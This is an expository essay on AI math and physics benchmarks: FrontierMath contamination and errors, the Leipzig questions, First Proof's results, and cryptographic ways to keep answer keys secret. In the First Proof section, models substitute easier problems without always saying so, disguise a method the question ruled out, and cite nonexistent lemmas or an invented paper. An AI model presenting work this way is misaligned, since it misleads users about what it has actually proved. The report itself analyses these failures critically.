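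GPT-5.2 Pro failed 23 of the 28 Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI held, which is good evidence against wholesale memorisation. Comparing scores on problems with and without OpenAI-held solutions is much less useful for detecting small effects. OpenAI held the solutions to 237 problems in Tiers 1–3 but not to another 53. With groups of that size and a score near 50%, a standard calculation shows that a gap must be about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. The Tier 4 groups are so small that even GPT-5.4 Pro's 30-point gap could be chance.

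The Tier 4 results also suggest that the held-out problems were easier for these models. If so, some contamination could go unnoticed, because a model might gain ten points from having seen the other problems and still score lower on them because they are harder. Choosing the held-out problems at random, as Epoch said it would for the set of 50, reduces this risk but can't remove it when the groups are small.

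The comparison also would not reveal the use that worried the critics most. If OpenAI had tested many experimental models on FrontierMath and kept the best designs, those designs would probably do better on the held-out problems as well, because both groups need similar skills. The seen and unseen scores would rise together, just as they would if the model had become better at mathematics for any other reason. The model would have become better to some extent, but its FrontierMath score might exaggerate how good it was at other kinds of mathematics.

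### Tier 4 from about 5% to 97.6%

When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, its page of sample problems predicted that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best scores then rose as follows:

| Date | Model | Score | Private problems in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | 48 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 48 |
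| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 48 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 41 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 41 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 41 |

The number of problems changed because many were wrong. According to henry, OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the set. Epoch released the full review on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. On Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven, which left 43, including the two public ones.

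Epoch had previously thought the set contained far fewer errors. In 2024, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. Secrecy probably made the errors last longer, but publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a mistake. Epoch didn't correct the statement of one public sample problem until January 2026, after several models had given the right answer to the misprinted version.

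The errors made the older scores too low, because a model can't earn a point for a correct answer if the stored answer is wrong. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. If all 19 faulty problems were private and it scored on none of them, it solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. That is an upper limit, because some errors may have been harmless. Even so, the jump from 38% to 83% between March and the middle of the year reflects the corrections as well as better models.

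The final score is easier to interpret. Astra's 97.6% is 40 of the 41 private problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%. If the score covers the whole private set, as Epoch's scores normally do, Astra missed at most one of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had never held, so memorised solutions can't explain most of its success. By then Epoch had tested several OpenAI models on the held-out questions, at least twice through the ChatGPT website, so the questions had passed through OpenAI's systems. But the answers had not, so a model would still have had to solve the problems.

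Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem was one of Pantone's. He said earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

### Repeated attempts and the Leipzig questions

A problem counts as "solved at least once" if any model has ever answered it correctly. The number of such problems can be much higher than the score of any single run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a small example, in which GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but eight distinct problems (17%) in total.

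The arithmetic is simple for a single problem. If a model has probability p of solving it on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1 and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, so a model that fails nine times out of ten has about an 88% chance of getting the problem right at least once in twenty attempts. By the same formula, a 1% chance of guessing an answer becomes about 18% over twenty attempts, so a test that allows many attempts needs answers that are even harder to guess.

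The formula can't be applied to a whole benchmark with one value of p, because p varies between problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3. One run solved 29% of the problems, two runs solved 35%, eight solved 43% and all 32 solved 46%. If every problem had a 29% chance of being solved in each run, two runs would have solved about half of them and 32 runs nearly all. GPT-5 could solve some problems almost every time and others apparently never. Epoch chose ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each 100 more times, and it solved none of them.

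A larger experiment with repeated attempts took place in Leipzig. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, describe 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in April and May 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop. As in FrontierMath, the answers are short and hard to guess. The questions build on published research, and the rules excluded any that needed unpublished results. Models then attempted all 100 questions in four stages:

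| Stage | Models | Attempts per model | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (May) | Five current models and their predecessors | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 (May) | Three of the current models | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 3 (June) | Two models that reason for longer | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 4 (September) | Seven newer models, two of them in two modes | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The number of unsolved questions fell from 41 to 16 mostly through repetition, because the three models in the second stage had already tried every question once. It then fell to two partly for other reasons. OpenAI's entry in the third stage, GPT-5.5 Pro, was a stronger version of the earlier GPT-5.5 and could search the web and run code, which the models in the first stage could not.

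The second-stage results show the effect of extra attempts most clearly. GPT-5.5 answered 52% of the 100 questions correctly in an average run and solved 75 of them at least once in 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15% and solved 44 at least once, but it solved 19 of those 44 in three or fewer of the 20 runs. Someone who asked Opus one of those 19 questions would usually get a wrong answer, and would have no answer key to identify the right one among 20 replies.

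The way questions were chosen and revised also lowered the first-stage scores. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of the five current models had answered it correctly, and many contributors rewrote their questions after seeing the models' replies. This favoured questions that the models had failed partly by chance, so some improvement on a second try was likely even if nothing else changed. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions in its single first-stage attempt and an average of 52 per run in the second stage, and this selection may account for part of the difference.

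Some questions were also easier to guess than the organisers wanted. Stump and colleagues admit that several had only a handful of possible answers. With three models making 20 attempts each, a few of the newly solved questions may have been lucky guesses. Mistakes in the answers also affected the count. During the second and third stages, the authors corrected four answers, three of them to match GPT-5.5 Pro's.

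Tools made a large difference in the fourth stage. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions when it could run code. Without code, and at a slightly lower effort setting, it solved 68, partly because it often used up its whole token budget on web searches. Better models did not fully replace repeated attempts. Four questions went unsolved by every model in the fourth stage, but weaker models had solved two of them in the second stage, when they had 20 attempts each.

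The Leipzig questions have been public since June 2026, but the answers remain private. Stump and colleagues expect later models to score higher partly because the papers behind the questions will enter their training data, and they think this may already have affected the September results. They therefore present their result as a series of dated scores and give no single figure for how well AI does on the collection.

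## First Proof, first round: ten unpublished problems and a one-week deadline

First Proof requires proofs, whereas FrontierMath and the Leipzig questions require only short answers, which a model can get right without proving anything. Eleven mathematicians published the ten First Proof questions, drawn from their own research, on 5 February 2026. They posted their solutions encrypted and promised to decrypt them just before midnight on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions on any AI system.

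### How the team chose the questions

The group first met in December 2025. Its members took no money from AI companies and agreed not to work for one during the project. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford had earlier turned down an invitation to write benchmark problems, which can pay about $5,000 each, because he wanted "a broader, independent and public effort".

Most of the questions are lemmas, or intermediate steps, from papers that the authors had not yet released. Howlett notes that mathematicians don't usually publish such steps as separate papers.

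Each question had to have a proof of roughly five pages or less, because the models' longer answers were worse. The team also avoided questions that depend on pictures. In *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Star, 2026), an interview reprinted from The New York Times, they said that models were notoriously bad at visual reasoning and that they would have included a picture if they had wanted the test to be hostile.

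Over a few weeks the team tried about 20 candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They chose ten by four criteria:

- The models had not turned up an existing answer that the authors didn't know about.
- A one-page statement was enough for the models to restate the question in their own words.
- The question's authors agreed to release a human proof of the right length in time.
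- Nobody on the team contributed more than one question.

None of these criteria required the models to fail, whereas the Leipzig organisers rejected any question that too many models had answered. At least one author, the applied mathematician Tamara Kolda, tried to make her question easier to follow. She found that a model had ignored key information in an early version, so she added more explicit instructions.

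The team also wanted to use the extra candidates to find the boundary between questions that models could and could not solve. Abouzaid and colleagues give no results for the candidates they left out, so we can't tell whether the final ten were harder or easier than the rest.

By testing the questions on AI models, the team also sent them to the companies that run those models. The team opted out of having its chats used for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30, with exceptions that allowed longer storage. The companies therefore had versions of the questions, but not the team's solutions, on their servers before the questions became public.

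### Public questions, open search and a deadline

First Proof published its questions, so it could use them only once, but any mathematician could check whether they were clear, fair and new. FrontierMath had no such outside check, and many of its errors remained for more than a year. First Proof also allowed internet search, since mathematicians use it in their own work.

Only answers submitted after the deadline could have drawn on the organisers' solutions. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind e-mailed its answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline to show that they were produced without those solutions. The deadline also had to be early, because people might solve the published questions and post their answers.

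Publishing the questions and allowing search were both sensible choices, but together they made it possible for one entrant's answer to reach another, even within a week. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe a run in which their model found a very recent write-up of a theorem suspiciously close to the one it needed. They suspected that another entrant had posted it, and then told their models not to use any references from 2026.

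The team declined to call the set a benchmark, writing that ten questions were too few and that they had no formal grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so a grader can't grade an answer just by comparing it with the official one. In their June report on the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues added that in February they had neither enforced rules nor graded the entries. They had hoped to learn how to prompt the systems, how to grade the answers and whether they had missed any contamination.

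Marking the answers was very hard. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says that the models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" alongside their correct proofs. Some answers had a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, or cited a real theorem as if it were stronger than it is.

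### Question 6: light sets in a network

Daniel Spielman of Yale contributed a question about networks that needs less background than the others. A *graph* is a set of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that each connect two vertices. If every vertex has a number, each edge has a difference between the numbers at its two ends. The sum of the squares of these differences is small if neighbouring vertices have similar numbers.

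The graph's *Laplacian* is a table of numbers, L, that encodes this sum. Its diagonal entries count the edges at each vertex. Its other entries are −1 for two vertices with an edge between them and 0 for two vertices without one. If x is the list of numbers on the vertices, then

xᵀLx = the sum of (xₛ − xₜ)² over all edges between vertices s and t

A set S of vertices has its own Laplacian and its own sum, which use only the edges with both ends in S. S is *ε-light* if, whatever numbers we write on the vertices, its sum is at most ε times the sum over the whole graph. A set with no edges inside it is always ε-light, because its sum is zero.

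Take the complete graph on 100 vertices, in which every two vertices share an edge, and let ε = 0.1. Choose a set S of k ≥ 2 vertices. Write 1 on one vertex of S, −1 on another, and 0 on every other vertex of the graph. The edge between the two chosen vertices contributes (1 − (−1))² = 4. Each of the two also has edges to the other 98 vertices, and each of those edges contributes 1. The sum over the whole graph is 4 + 2 × 98 = 200. Over the edges inside S, it is 4 + 2(k − 2) = 2k.

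| Vertices in S | Sum inside S | Sum over the whole graph | Share inside S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| 11 | 22 | 200 | 11% |

A set of 11 or more vertices therefore fails. To show that smaller sets pass, we have to rule out other numbers that would give S a larger share. For any k numbers, the squared differences between all pairs add up to k times their scatter, which is the sum of their squared distances from their average. If S has k vertices, the sum inside S is therefore k times the scatter of the numbers in S, and the sum over the whole graph is 100 times the scatter of all the numbers. The scatter in S can't exceed the scatter of the whole, so the share inside S is at most k/100. A set of two or more vertices is thus 0.1-light exactly when it has at most 10.

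If this graph has n vertices, its largest ε-light set has εn vertices. Spielman asked whether there is a fixed number c > 0 such that every graph with n vertices has, for every ε between 0 and 1, an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices.

The constant can't be more than 1/2. Suppose a graph consists of 50 separate pairs of vertices, each joined by an edge. If S contains both ends of an edge, we can write 1 on one end and 0 on every other vertex, and the whole sum then lies inside S. A light set can therefore contain at most one vertex from each pair, or 50 of the 100 vertices, however close ε is to 1.

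Spielman proved that c = 1/42 works. His proof builds the set one vertex at a time and keeps the share inside the set below a moving limit. The limit starts at ε/2 and rises by 21/n with each new vertex, so it reaches ε after εn/42 steps, which gives the value of c. At each step, at least half of the remaining vertices can be added while keeping the share below the limit, and more than half can be added without making the total weight of the edges leaving the set too large, which would cause problems in later steps. At least one vertex therefore meets both conditions, and the proof adds it.

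He had found the lemma while working on a 2015 paper and left it out because the main results didn't depend on it. It had probably been unpublished for about ten years when First Proof used it.

### Two correct proofs out of ten

On 4 and 5 February the team gave the final questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. One prompt warned that the answer might not be on the internet, and another told the model not to search the web. Both asked for a complete proof at the standard of the mathematical literature. The team did not follow up with corrections or hints.

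In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reported that the models could produce confident proofs for all ten questions, but only the proofs for Questions 9 and 10 were correct. Litt had expected two or three correct proofs from public models.

The count of two is fairly generous because it includes any question on which at least one attempt succeeded. One attempt at Question 9 was essentially correct, while others included the claim that the requested equations did not exist.

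In comments published with the solutions, Abouzaid and colleagues describe several kinds of failure. Sometimes the models solved an easier problem than the one posed. Question 2, from the number theorist Paul Nelson, asks for a single function that works for every member of a large family. In some answers, the models chose a different function for each member, which is much easier and already well known, and they said so in only some of those answers. The best attempt found a suitable function and correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not zero, but relied on a false claim to show this.

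In Question 3, Lauren Williams of Harvard asked for a random process that settles into a particular set of probabilities. The standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can do this for any probabilities by using their formula to set the rules of the process. Williams had ruled out this approach in the question, but the models' best solution used it anyway. Some versions disguised the formula by replacing it with an equivalent one. Other answers addressed a related problem that Williams and two co-authors had already solved in print.

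Other proofs failed at the hardest step. Abouzaid's Question 8 is about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces while preserving a geometric property. The models correctly smoothed the surface near each corner, with essentially the same argument as the human proof, but failed to combine these local smoothings. In one answer, the model assumed that the regions around the corners and edges need not overlap, although every edge ends at a corner. In another, the changes near the corners spoiled the next step along the edges. Abouzaid thought a lot of calculation could repair both proofs.

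For Question 5, from Andrew Blumberg of Columbia, the best answers stated essentially the right theorem and followed the outline of an earlier paper, as the human proof does, but they skipped or garbled some details. Other attempts cited lemmas that do not exist, and one invented a paper. A marker who accepted repairable proofs might also have counted Questions 5 and 8, which would have doubled the score.

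On Spielman's question, Gemini gave a purported proof that the constant exists, but the final steps were very vague. ChatGPT replied that it could not answer and offered only the correct upper bound of 1/2, which was more useful than a false proof. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist on the team, told The New York Times that the models were like a weak student who writes "and therefore" and prays. He said they generally gave too much detail on easy steps and very little at the crux.

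A few approaches could never have worked. Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley asked in Question 4 about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality does not hold for all polynomials, so any proof must use the fact that the roots are real. The only attempt at the general case did not use that fact.

In Question 7, Shmuel Weinberger of the University of Chicago asked whether certain groups can arise from a particular kind of closed manifold, a higher-dimensional analogue of a closed surface. The answer is no. The models tried to prove this from two general properties of such manifolds, but a published construction has both properties and also has such a group, so no argument from those properties alone can succeed. An expert who knows the construction can reject such a proof without finding the false line. Abouzaid, by contrast, knew that one of the answers to his question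 must have a gap, but found it only after reading carefully.

### The homepage sketch and the 2024 paper

The tests also showed that two of the questions were less secret than the team had intended. Hairer's Question 1 concerns a random field from quantum field theory, the Φ⁴₃ measure. The question is whether adding a fixed smooth function to every sample of the field changes which events have probability zero. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that it does, and that the original and shifted fields are as different as possible in this respect, so a single sample is in principle enough to tell with certainty whether the function was added.

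Hairer had posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage, and an archived copy was still online. ChatGPT's answer simply quoted the sketch and described it as containing a detailed proof. Hairer did not accept this, because mathematicians don't treat a rough sketch in an unpublished note as an established result. Other attempts started from a false statement about the field and reasoned correctly from it to a wrong answer.

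The sketch revealed that the answer was no, so a model that found the sketch would have earned full marks on a test that checked only the final answer. But First Proof required a proof, and the models of February 2026 could not fill in what the sketch left out. A stronger model might have done so, and graders would then have had to decide how much credit belonged to the sketch.

Question 9, from Joe Kileel of the University of Texas at Austin, was much closer to published work. *Tensor-Based Synchronization and the Low-Rankness of the Block Trifocal Tensor* (Miao, Lerman and Kileel, 2024) studies how to recover the positions and orientations of cameras from arrays of numbers that each describe three views of a scene. Question 9 extends one of that paper's theorems from three cameras at a time to four. It asks whether a fixed kind of polynomial equation can detect when unknown scaling factors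 on the arrays follow a simple pattern.

Howlett calls the existing proof "nearly identical". Kileel says, more cautiously, that a model that found and understood the 2024 paper would have a "warm-start".

We don't know whether the successful model had that advantage. Its answer came from the prompt that prohibited web search, so if it complied, any help from the paper must have come through its training data. It used the same equations as Kileel but gave a different proof that they work. That makes simple copying unlikely, although knowing which equations had worked for three cameras would have been a large hint.

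The other correct answer also drew on published work. Kolda's Question 10 asks for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations that arises from incomplete data. The best answer needed less computation than her own solution and contained an idea she had missed. Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that Gemini's and ChatGPT's answers were so similar that she suspected a common source. She searched for the technique and found the main idea in an older paper that neither answer had cited. She still planned to borrow parts of the solution, with better attribution.

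Both correct proofs therefore answered questions on which important material was already in print, so they are weaker evidence of originality than they would otherwise be. Related published work did not guarantee success, though. The models had a published outline for Question 5 and still got the details wrong, and on Question 3 some of them drifted towards the wrong problem because of the published result.

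### What "never on the internet" can mean

Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that the answers had never appeared "on the internet, in talks, or in any public forum", and Tao later described them in similar terms. This seems true of complete proofs for all ten questions. However, a proof sketch for Question 1 was already public, as was a proof of the neighbouring case for Question 9.

The selection process was unlikely to catch either problem. The team's first criterion excluded questions for which a model had found an answer unknown to the authors, but Hairer and Kileel had written the relevant material themselves. An author who has spent years on a subject may not think of an old note or the previous paper as a leak. Asking another specialist in the field to look for related work would probably catch more such cases than relying on the author or a model alone.

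No search could establish that a proof's ingredients are new, and requiring this would rule out every question. As Litt put it, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." A more realistic standard is that no complete proof or sketch is public and that the authors list the closest known results before the test. Readers could then judge a correct answer against what was already available. The First Proof team published this information only with the solutions, after the models had answered.

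### What ten lemmas can measure

The ten questions were not a random sample of all such lemmas, since they came from ten people who volunteered them and left out long proofs and pictures. Even if the sample had been random, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Most fields also had only one question, so the results can't show whether the models were worse at topology than at probability.

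Using lemmas also removed much of the work of research, because the authors had already found a useful statement with a fairly short proof. The prompts included an assurance that each question had an answer, whereas a mathematician may spend weeks trying to prove a false lemma.

But not all the questions were minor. Weinberger had listed the problem behind Question 7 as open in a 2023 book, before he and two colleagues solved it. A lemma can also be as hard to prove as many published theorems and remain obscure only because nobody needs it outside one paper.

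The team's score of two was probably well below what AI systems could do at the time. According to Scientific American, outside groups that linked several public models solved one more problem. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using their own systems, brought the combined total to as many as eight problems solved at least in part. The magazine suggested that the companies might have had better models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians. The First Proof team could not tell which, because they had not run those systems.

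## Keeping answers secret: encryption, commitments and grading servers

First Proof's organisers, who encrypted the solutions on 5 February, had to guarantee that nobody outside the team could read them before the deadline and that nobody on the team could change them after posting. The first property is secrecy, and cryptographers call the second *binding*.

Binding matters because organisers can read the AI answers before they publish their own. The best AI answer to Kolda's Question 10 contained an idea that she had missed. She acknowledged this, but a less honest author could have added the idea to the official solution and claimed to have had it all along. On a yes-or-no question, an author who found a mistake at the last minute could switch the official answer without telling anyone.

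Posting the encrypted file gave the organisers evidence of what they had written before the answers came in. Secrecy alone didn't require posting it, because a file on an author's laptop is harder to get at than an encrypted file on a public website, which anyone can copy and take their time trying to decrypt.

### An encrypted file with a promised date

At the launch, Scientific American wrote that the answers "will decrypt just before midnight on February 13". An ordinary encrypted file has no timer and opens only when somebody supplies the key, so the date was a promise from the people who had the key. They kept the promise, and Howlett reports that the team revealed the solutions early on 14 February. In March, Abouzaid and colleagues published the solutions in their paper and stated that they were identical to the encrypted ones.

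An outsider who wants to confirm that statement needs a copy of the encrypted file from before the deadline, because the organisers control their own website and could replace the file. She also needs the key, since a readable document alone shows only what the organisers say now. The encryption must also prevent the organisers from decrypting the same file to a different text, which not all encryption does.

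Suppose the secret answer is 9811, as in the FrontierMath sample problem, and the author encrypts it by adding a secret key digit by digit, ignoring carries. With the key 5459, the encrypted answer is 4260. The secrecy is perfect, because any four-digit answer could have produced 4260 with a suitable key. But the encryption does not bind the author to any answer, because the author can later claim that the key was 3817, which decrypts 4260 to 1453.

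That cipher needs a key as long as the message. File encryption programs use short keys, and a wrong key almost always produces gibberish, so an author is very unlikely to find a second key that turns a posted file into a different proof. An author who plans this before posting has a better chance, because some widely used ciphers let someone build a file that decrypts to two different readable documents under two keys. First Proof's team had little reason to do this, but a test with prize money might need a stronger safeguard.

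Encryption also protects only the encrypted copy. Hairer's proof sketch for Question 1 was readable on an archived web page throughout the week that his official solution was encrypted.

### Hash commitments

A *hash commitment* gives binding more directly. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and for a good function nobody knows how to find two texts with the same code. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. For "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3, so changing one letter changes the whole code. The procedure has three steps:

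1. **Commit.** The author computes the hash of the secret text and publishes it.
2. **Reveal.** After the deadline, the author publishes the text.
3. **Check.** Anyone can hash the text and compare the result with the published code.

A hash commitment has no key to leak or lose, and the hash is short enough to print in the same paper as the questions, where the authors can't change it later. But nobody can recover the text from the hash, so the commitment is useless if the authors lose their solutions or refuse to publish them.

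Entrants can use commitments too. In First Proof's first round, Google DeepMind e-mailed its answers to the organisers shortly before the deadline, and only the organisers can vouch for that e-mail. Publishing a hash of the answers instead would have let anyone verify that they existed before the deadline. It would also have kept the answers out of other entrants' web searches, whereas an early write-up can be found. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos suspected that their model had found one.

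However, a hash does not prove that an entrant made only one commitment. An entrant could publish hashes of twenty proofs and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Organisers who accept hashes therefore have to make each entrant register a fixed number of them in advance, for the same reason that CASP limits a laboratory's entries.

Short answers need more protection. Suppose a benchmark publishes the SHA-256 hash of a whole number below one million. An attacker can't reverse the hash, but can hash every number from 0 to 999,999 and look for a match. At ten million hashes a second, this takes a tenth of a second.

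The remedy is a *salt*, a long random string that the author attaches to the answer before hashing and keeps secret until the reveal. With a 128-bit salt, the attacker has to try each of the million answers with each of 2¹²⁸ possible salts, about 3.4 × 10⁴⁴ combinations. At the reveal, the author publishes the salt with the answer, so checking is as easy as before.

The author should also fix the length of the salt in advance. Otherwise, if the full string ends in 79811, the author could choose after the deadline whether the answer is 9811 or 811 by changing where the salt ends.

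### Slow hashes that anyone can check

If the salt is secret, nobody can check a guess until the author reveals the salt. Some test makers instead want a public file that lets anyone grade their own system at any time without learning the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed this for dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where a public list of questions and correct answers would serve as a handbook.

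In his scheme, experts write questions with short answers and send an auditor the questions and hashes of the answers. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who send back hashes of their own answers. By comparing the hashes, the auditor can check whether the experts agree without seeing any answers. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answer or whose hashes disagree, and publishes the rest with their hashes.

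The salt in this scheme is the question itself, which is public. That stops an attacker from preparing one large table of hashes and using it on every question, but it doesn't stop him from guessing at a single question. Bricman relies on slow hashing for that. He describes settings at which one core of an ordinary 2023 processor needs about a minute per hash. For the whole number below one million, the options compare as follows:

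| Method | Combinations to try | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 without a salt | 1 million | 0.1 seconds |
| SHA-256 with a secret 128-bit salt | 3.4 × 10⁴⁴ | about 10³⁰ years |
| Slow hash with a public salt, one core | 1 million | about 23 months |
| Slow hash with a public salt, 1,000 cores | 1 million | about 17 hours |

The first two rows assume ten million hashes a second. A company with a data centre could easily afford the cost in the last row, so even a slow hash can't protect an answer this short. Trying both possible answers to a yes-or-no question takes only two hashes. Bricman therefore wants answers that are obscure as well as exact, such as the standard name of an unusual chemical.

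An attacker with a language model can also try the likely answers first. If the model gets a question right once in a hundred attempts, the attacker will need about a hundred hashes on average, which takes less than two hours on one core. Bricman concedes that his scheme's only defences against this are slow hashing and salting. He adds that a model that narrows the search that much arguably already had some of the knowledge.

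That reply is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a model is dangerous. It helps much less in measuring what a system can do in a one-shot run, because an entrant can keep trying until a hash matches and then claim that the first attempt succeeded. Bricman's scheme doesn't include a way to verify what people report about their own models, though he hopes that future cryptographic proofs might provide one.

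Slow hashes can't grade proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem almost never have the same wording, and changing a single comma changes the hash. First Proof could have used a hash to show that its official solutions had not changed, but referees would still have had to read the entrants' proofs.

The investment firm Paradigm hashed the solution to K4, an encrypted passage on the sculpture *Kryptos* at CIA headquarters. According to Paradigm's *Project Kryptos*, the sculptor typed the solution into a new computer, where a program hashed it with SHA-256 and sent the hash to Google's key-management service. Hashing suits a cipher's solution well because the solution is one exact text and too long to guess letter by letter.

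### Time-lock encryption

With a hash or an ordinary encrypted file, organisers can still release the answers late. *Time-lock encryption* prevents this because anyone can open the file after a set time without a key from the organisers.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a way to do this in 1996, using a calculation that takes a known number of steps. Suppose the organisers choose the primes p = 11 and q = 23 and publish only their product, 253. They also publish a starting number, 2, and a number of steps, 10. At each step, a solver squares the current number and keeps the remainder after division by 253:

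2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

The final number, 71, unlocks the file. Each squaring uses the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't make the calculation faster.

The organisers need a quicker way to find 71, or they would have to wait as long as everyone else. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴, because the exponent doubles each time. Since the organisers know the primes, they know that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220 steps. Dividing 1024 by 220 leaves 144, so they can compute 2¹⁴⁴ instead, which has the same remainder, 71.

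With numbers this small, the shortcut saves almost no work, and a solver could easily factorise 253 and use the shortcut too. Real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits. At a million squarings a second, a one-week puzzle takes about 600 billion squarings to solve, while the organisers need only a few thousand multiplications.

A time-lock puzzle can't guarantee a release date because it fixes only the amount of computation needed to solve it. In 1999 Rivest published one that he expected to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. A tenfold error like that would have opened First Proof's answers within a day. Someone also has to run the whole calculation, so starting late delays the release.

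In 2023 Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler published *tlock*, a version of timelock encryption tied to calendar time. It relies on drand, a public randomness service run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy. drand publishes a digital signature for each numbered round. The *tlock* slides on the website of the cryptographers' association IACR give the interval between rounds as three seconds.

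Anyone can encrypt a file for a future round using only the round's number and the group's public key. Decrypting it requires that round's signature, which doesn't exist until the group's computers produce it. To lock a file for eight days, an organiser would choose the round 230,400 rounds ahead. The software encrypts the file with an ordinary cipher and a short random key, then uses the round-based method to encrypt only the key.

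No single member of the group can produce a signature early, because that takes more than half of them. According to the documentation for drand's *tlock*, this protection holds only while the number of malicious members stays below the threshold. Users therefore have to trust a majority of the group rather than a single key holder. If a majority did collude, it could open every locked file early, perhaps without anyone noticing. If the service shut down, some files might never open. drand (2023) announced support for time-lock encryption on its main network in March of that year, so it was available when First Proof began.

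For a test like First Proof, a time lock would prove to entrants that the organisers could not release the answers late. It would not stop an organiser from telling a friend the answers, since the organisers would still have their own copies. It would also prevent them from postponing the release if somebody found a faulty question halfway through the week. FrontierMath's answers are supposed to stay private permanently, so a time lock would not help there.

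### A grading server: CritPt

Organisers can keep the answers secret permanently and still let outsiders run the test themselves. They can publish the questions, keep the answers on their own server and have it mark submissions. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this for research-level physics in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*.

More than 50 physicists wrote 71 challenges based on their own research, each at about the level of a first exercise for a new doctoral student. The challenges took an average of over 40 hours of expert work each. The team published one with its solution and kept the answers to the other 70 private.

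A program marks the answers, so they have to be numbers, formulas or short pieces of code. The benchmark avoids results such as 0, 1/2 or π, which turn up so often in physics that a model could guess them. The public example is about errors in a quantum computer. In one of its easier steps, two operations each go wrong with probability p. There are 15 equally likely kinds of error, and three of them leave the state unharmed. Each operation therefore does damage with probability 12p/15, and the answer is (1 − 12p/15)². Nobody is likely to guess the answer to the full challenge, which is 1 minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials with coefficients such as 253952/50625.

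CritPt's server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers and returns only the share that are correct. Each account can submit ten sets in 24 hours. These limits slow down attempts to extract the answers but don't prevent them. Bricman had pointed out that a count of correct answers can reveal individual ones, because someone can change one answer and see whether the count changes. A developer could send one real answer with 69 deliberately wrong ones and see whether the score was 0 or 1/70. Seventy such submissions would sort all of a model's answers into right and wrong, and one account could finish them in a week.

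This would confirm answers that the model had already found, but it would be little help on challenges for which the model had no candidate answer. A developer could also pay physicists to solve the public questions and train a model on their solutions. Hiding the answer key doesn't prevent that. FrontierMath's held-out problems are better protected against this because their statements are also private.

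The server also can't verify who produced the answers. A set of 70 answers could come from a single run of a model, the best of fifty runs or a group of physicists. The score proves that somebody had that many correct answers, but readers need to know who ran the model and how before treating it as evidence about a model working alone. For many CritPt scores, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ran the models itself.

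Scores in the original tests were very low. GPT-5 averaged 5.7% over five runs without tools, or about four of the 70 challenges. It reached 10.6% when it could run code and 12.6% when it could also search the web. Zhu and colleagues take the small gain from searching as confirmation that the answers were not online. The result fits that explanation, but a model that fails nearly nine in ten challenges might also fail to use a helpful page.

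They also split the challenges into smaller steps. When GPT-5 received the correct answer to each earlier step, its average score on the steps rose from 15.3% to 20.0%. An expert who corrected a model's intermediate results could therefore have raised its score noticeably, but the model would still have failed most steps.

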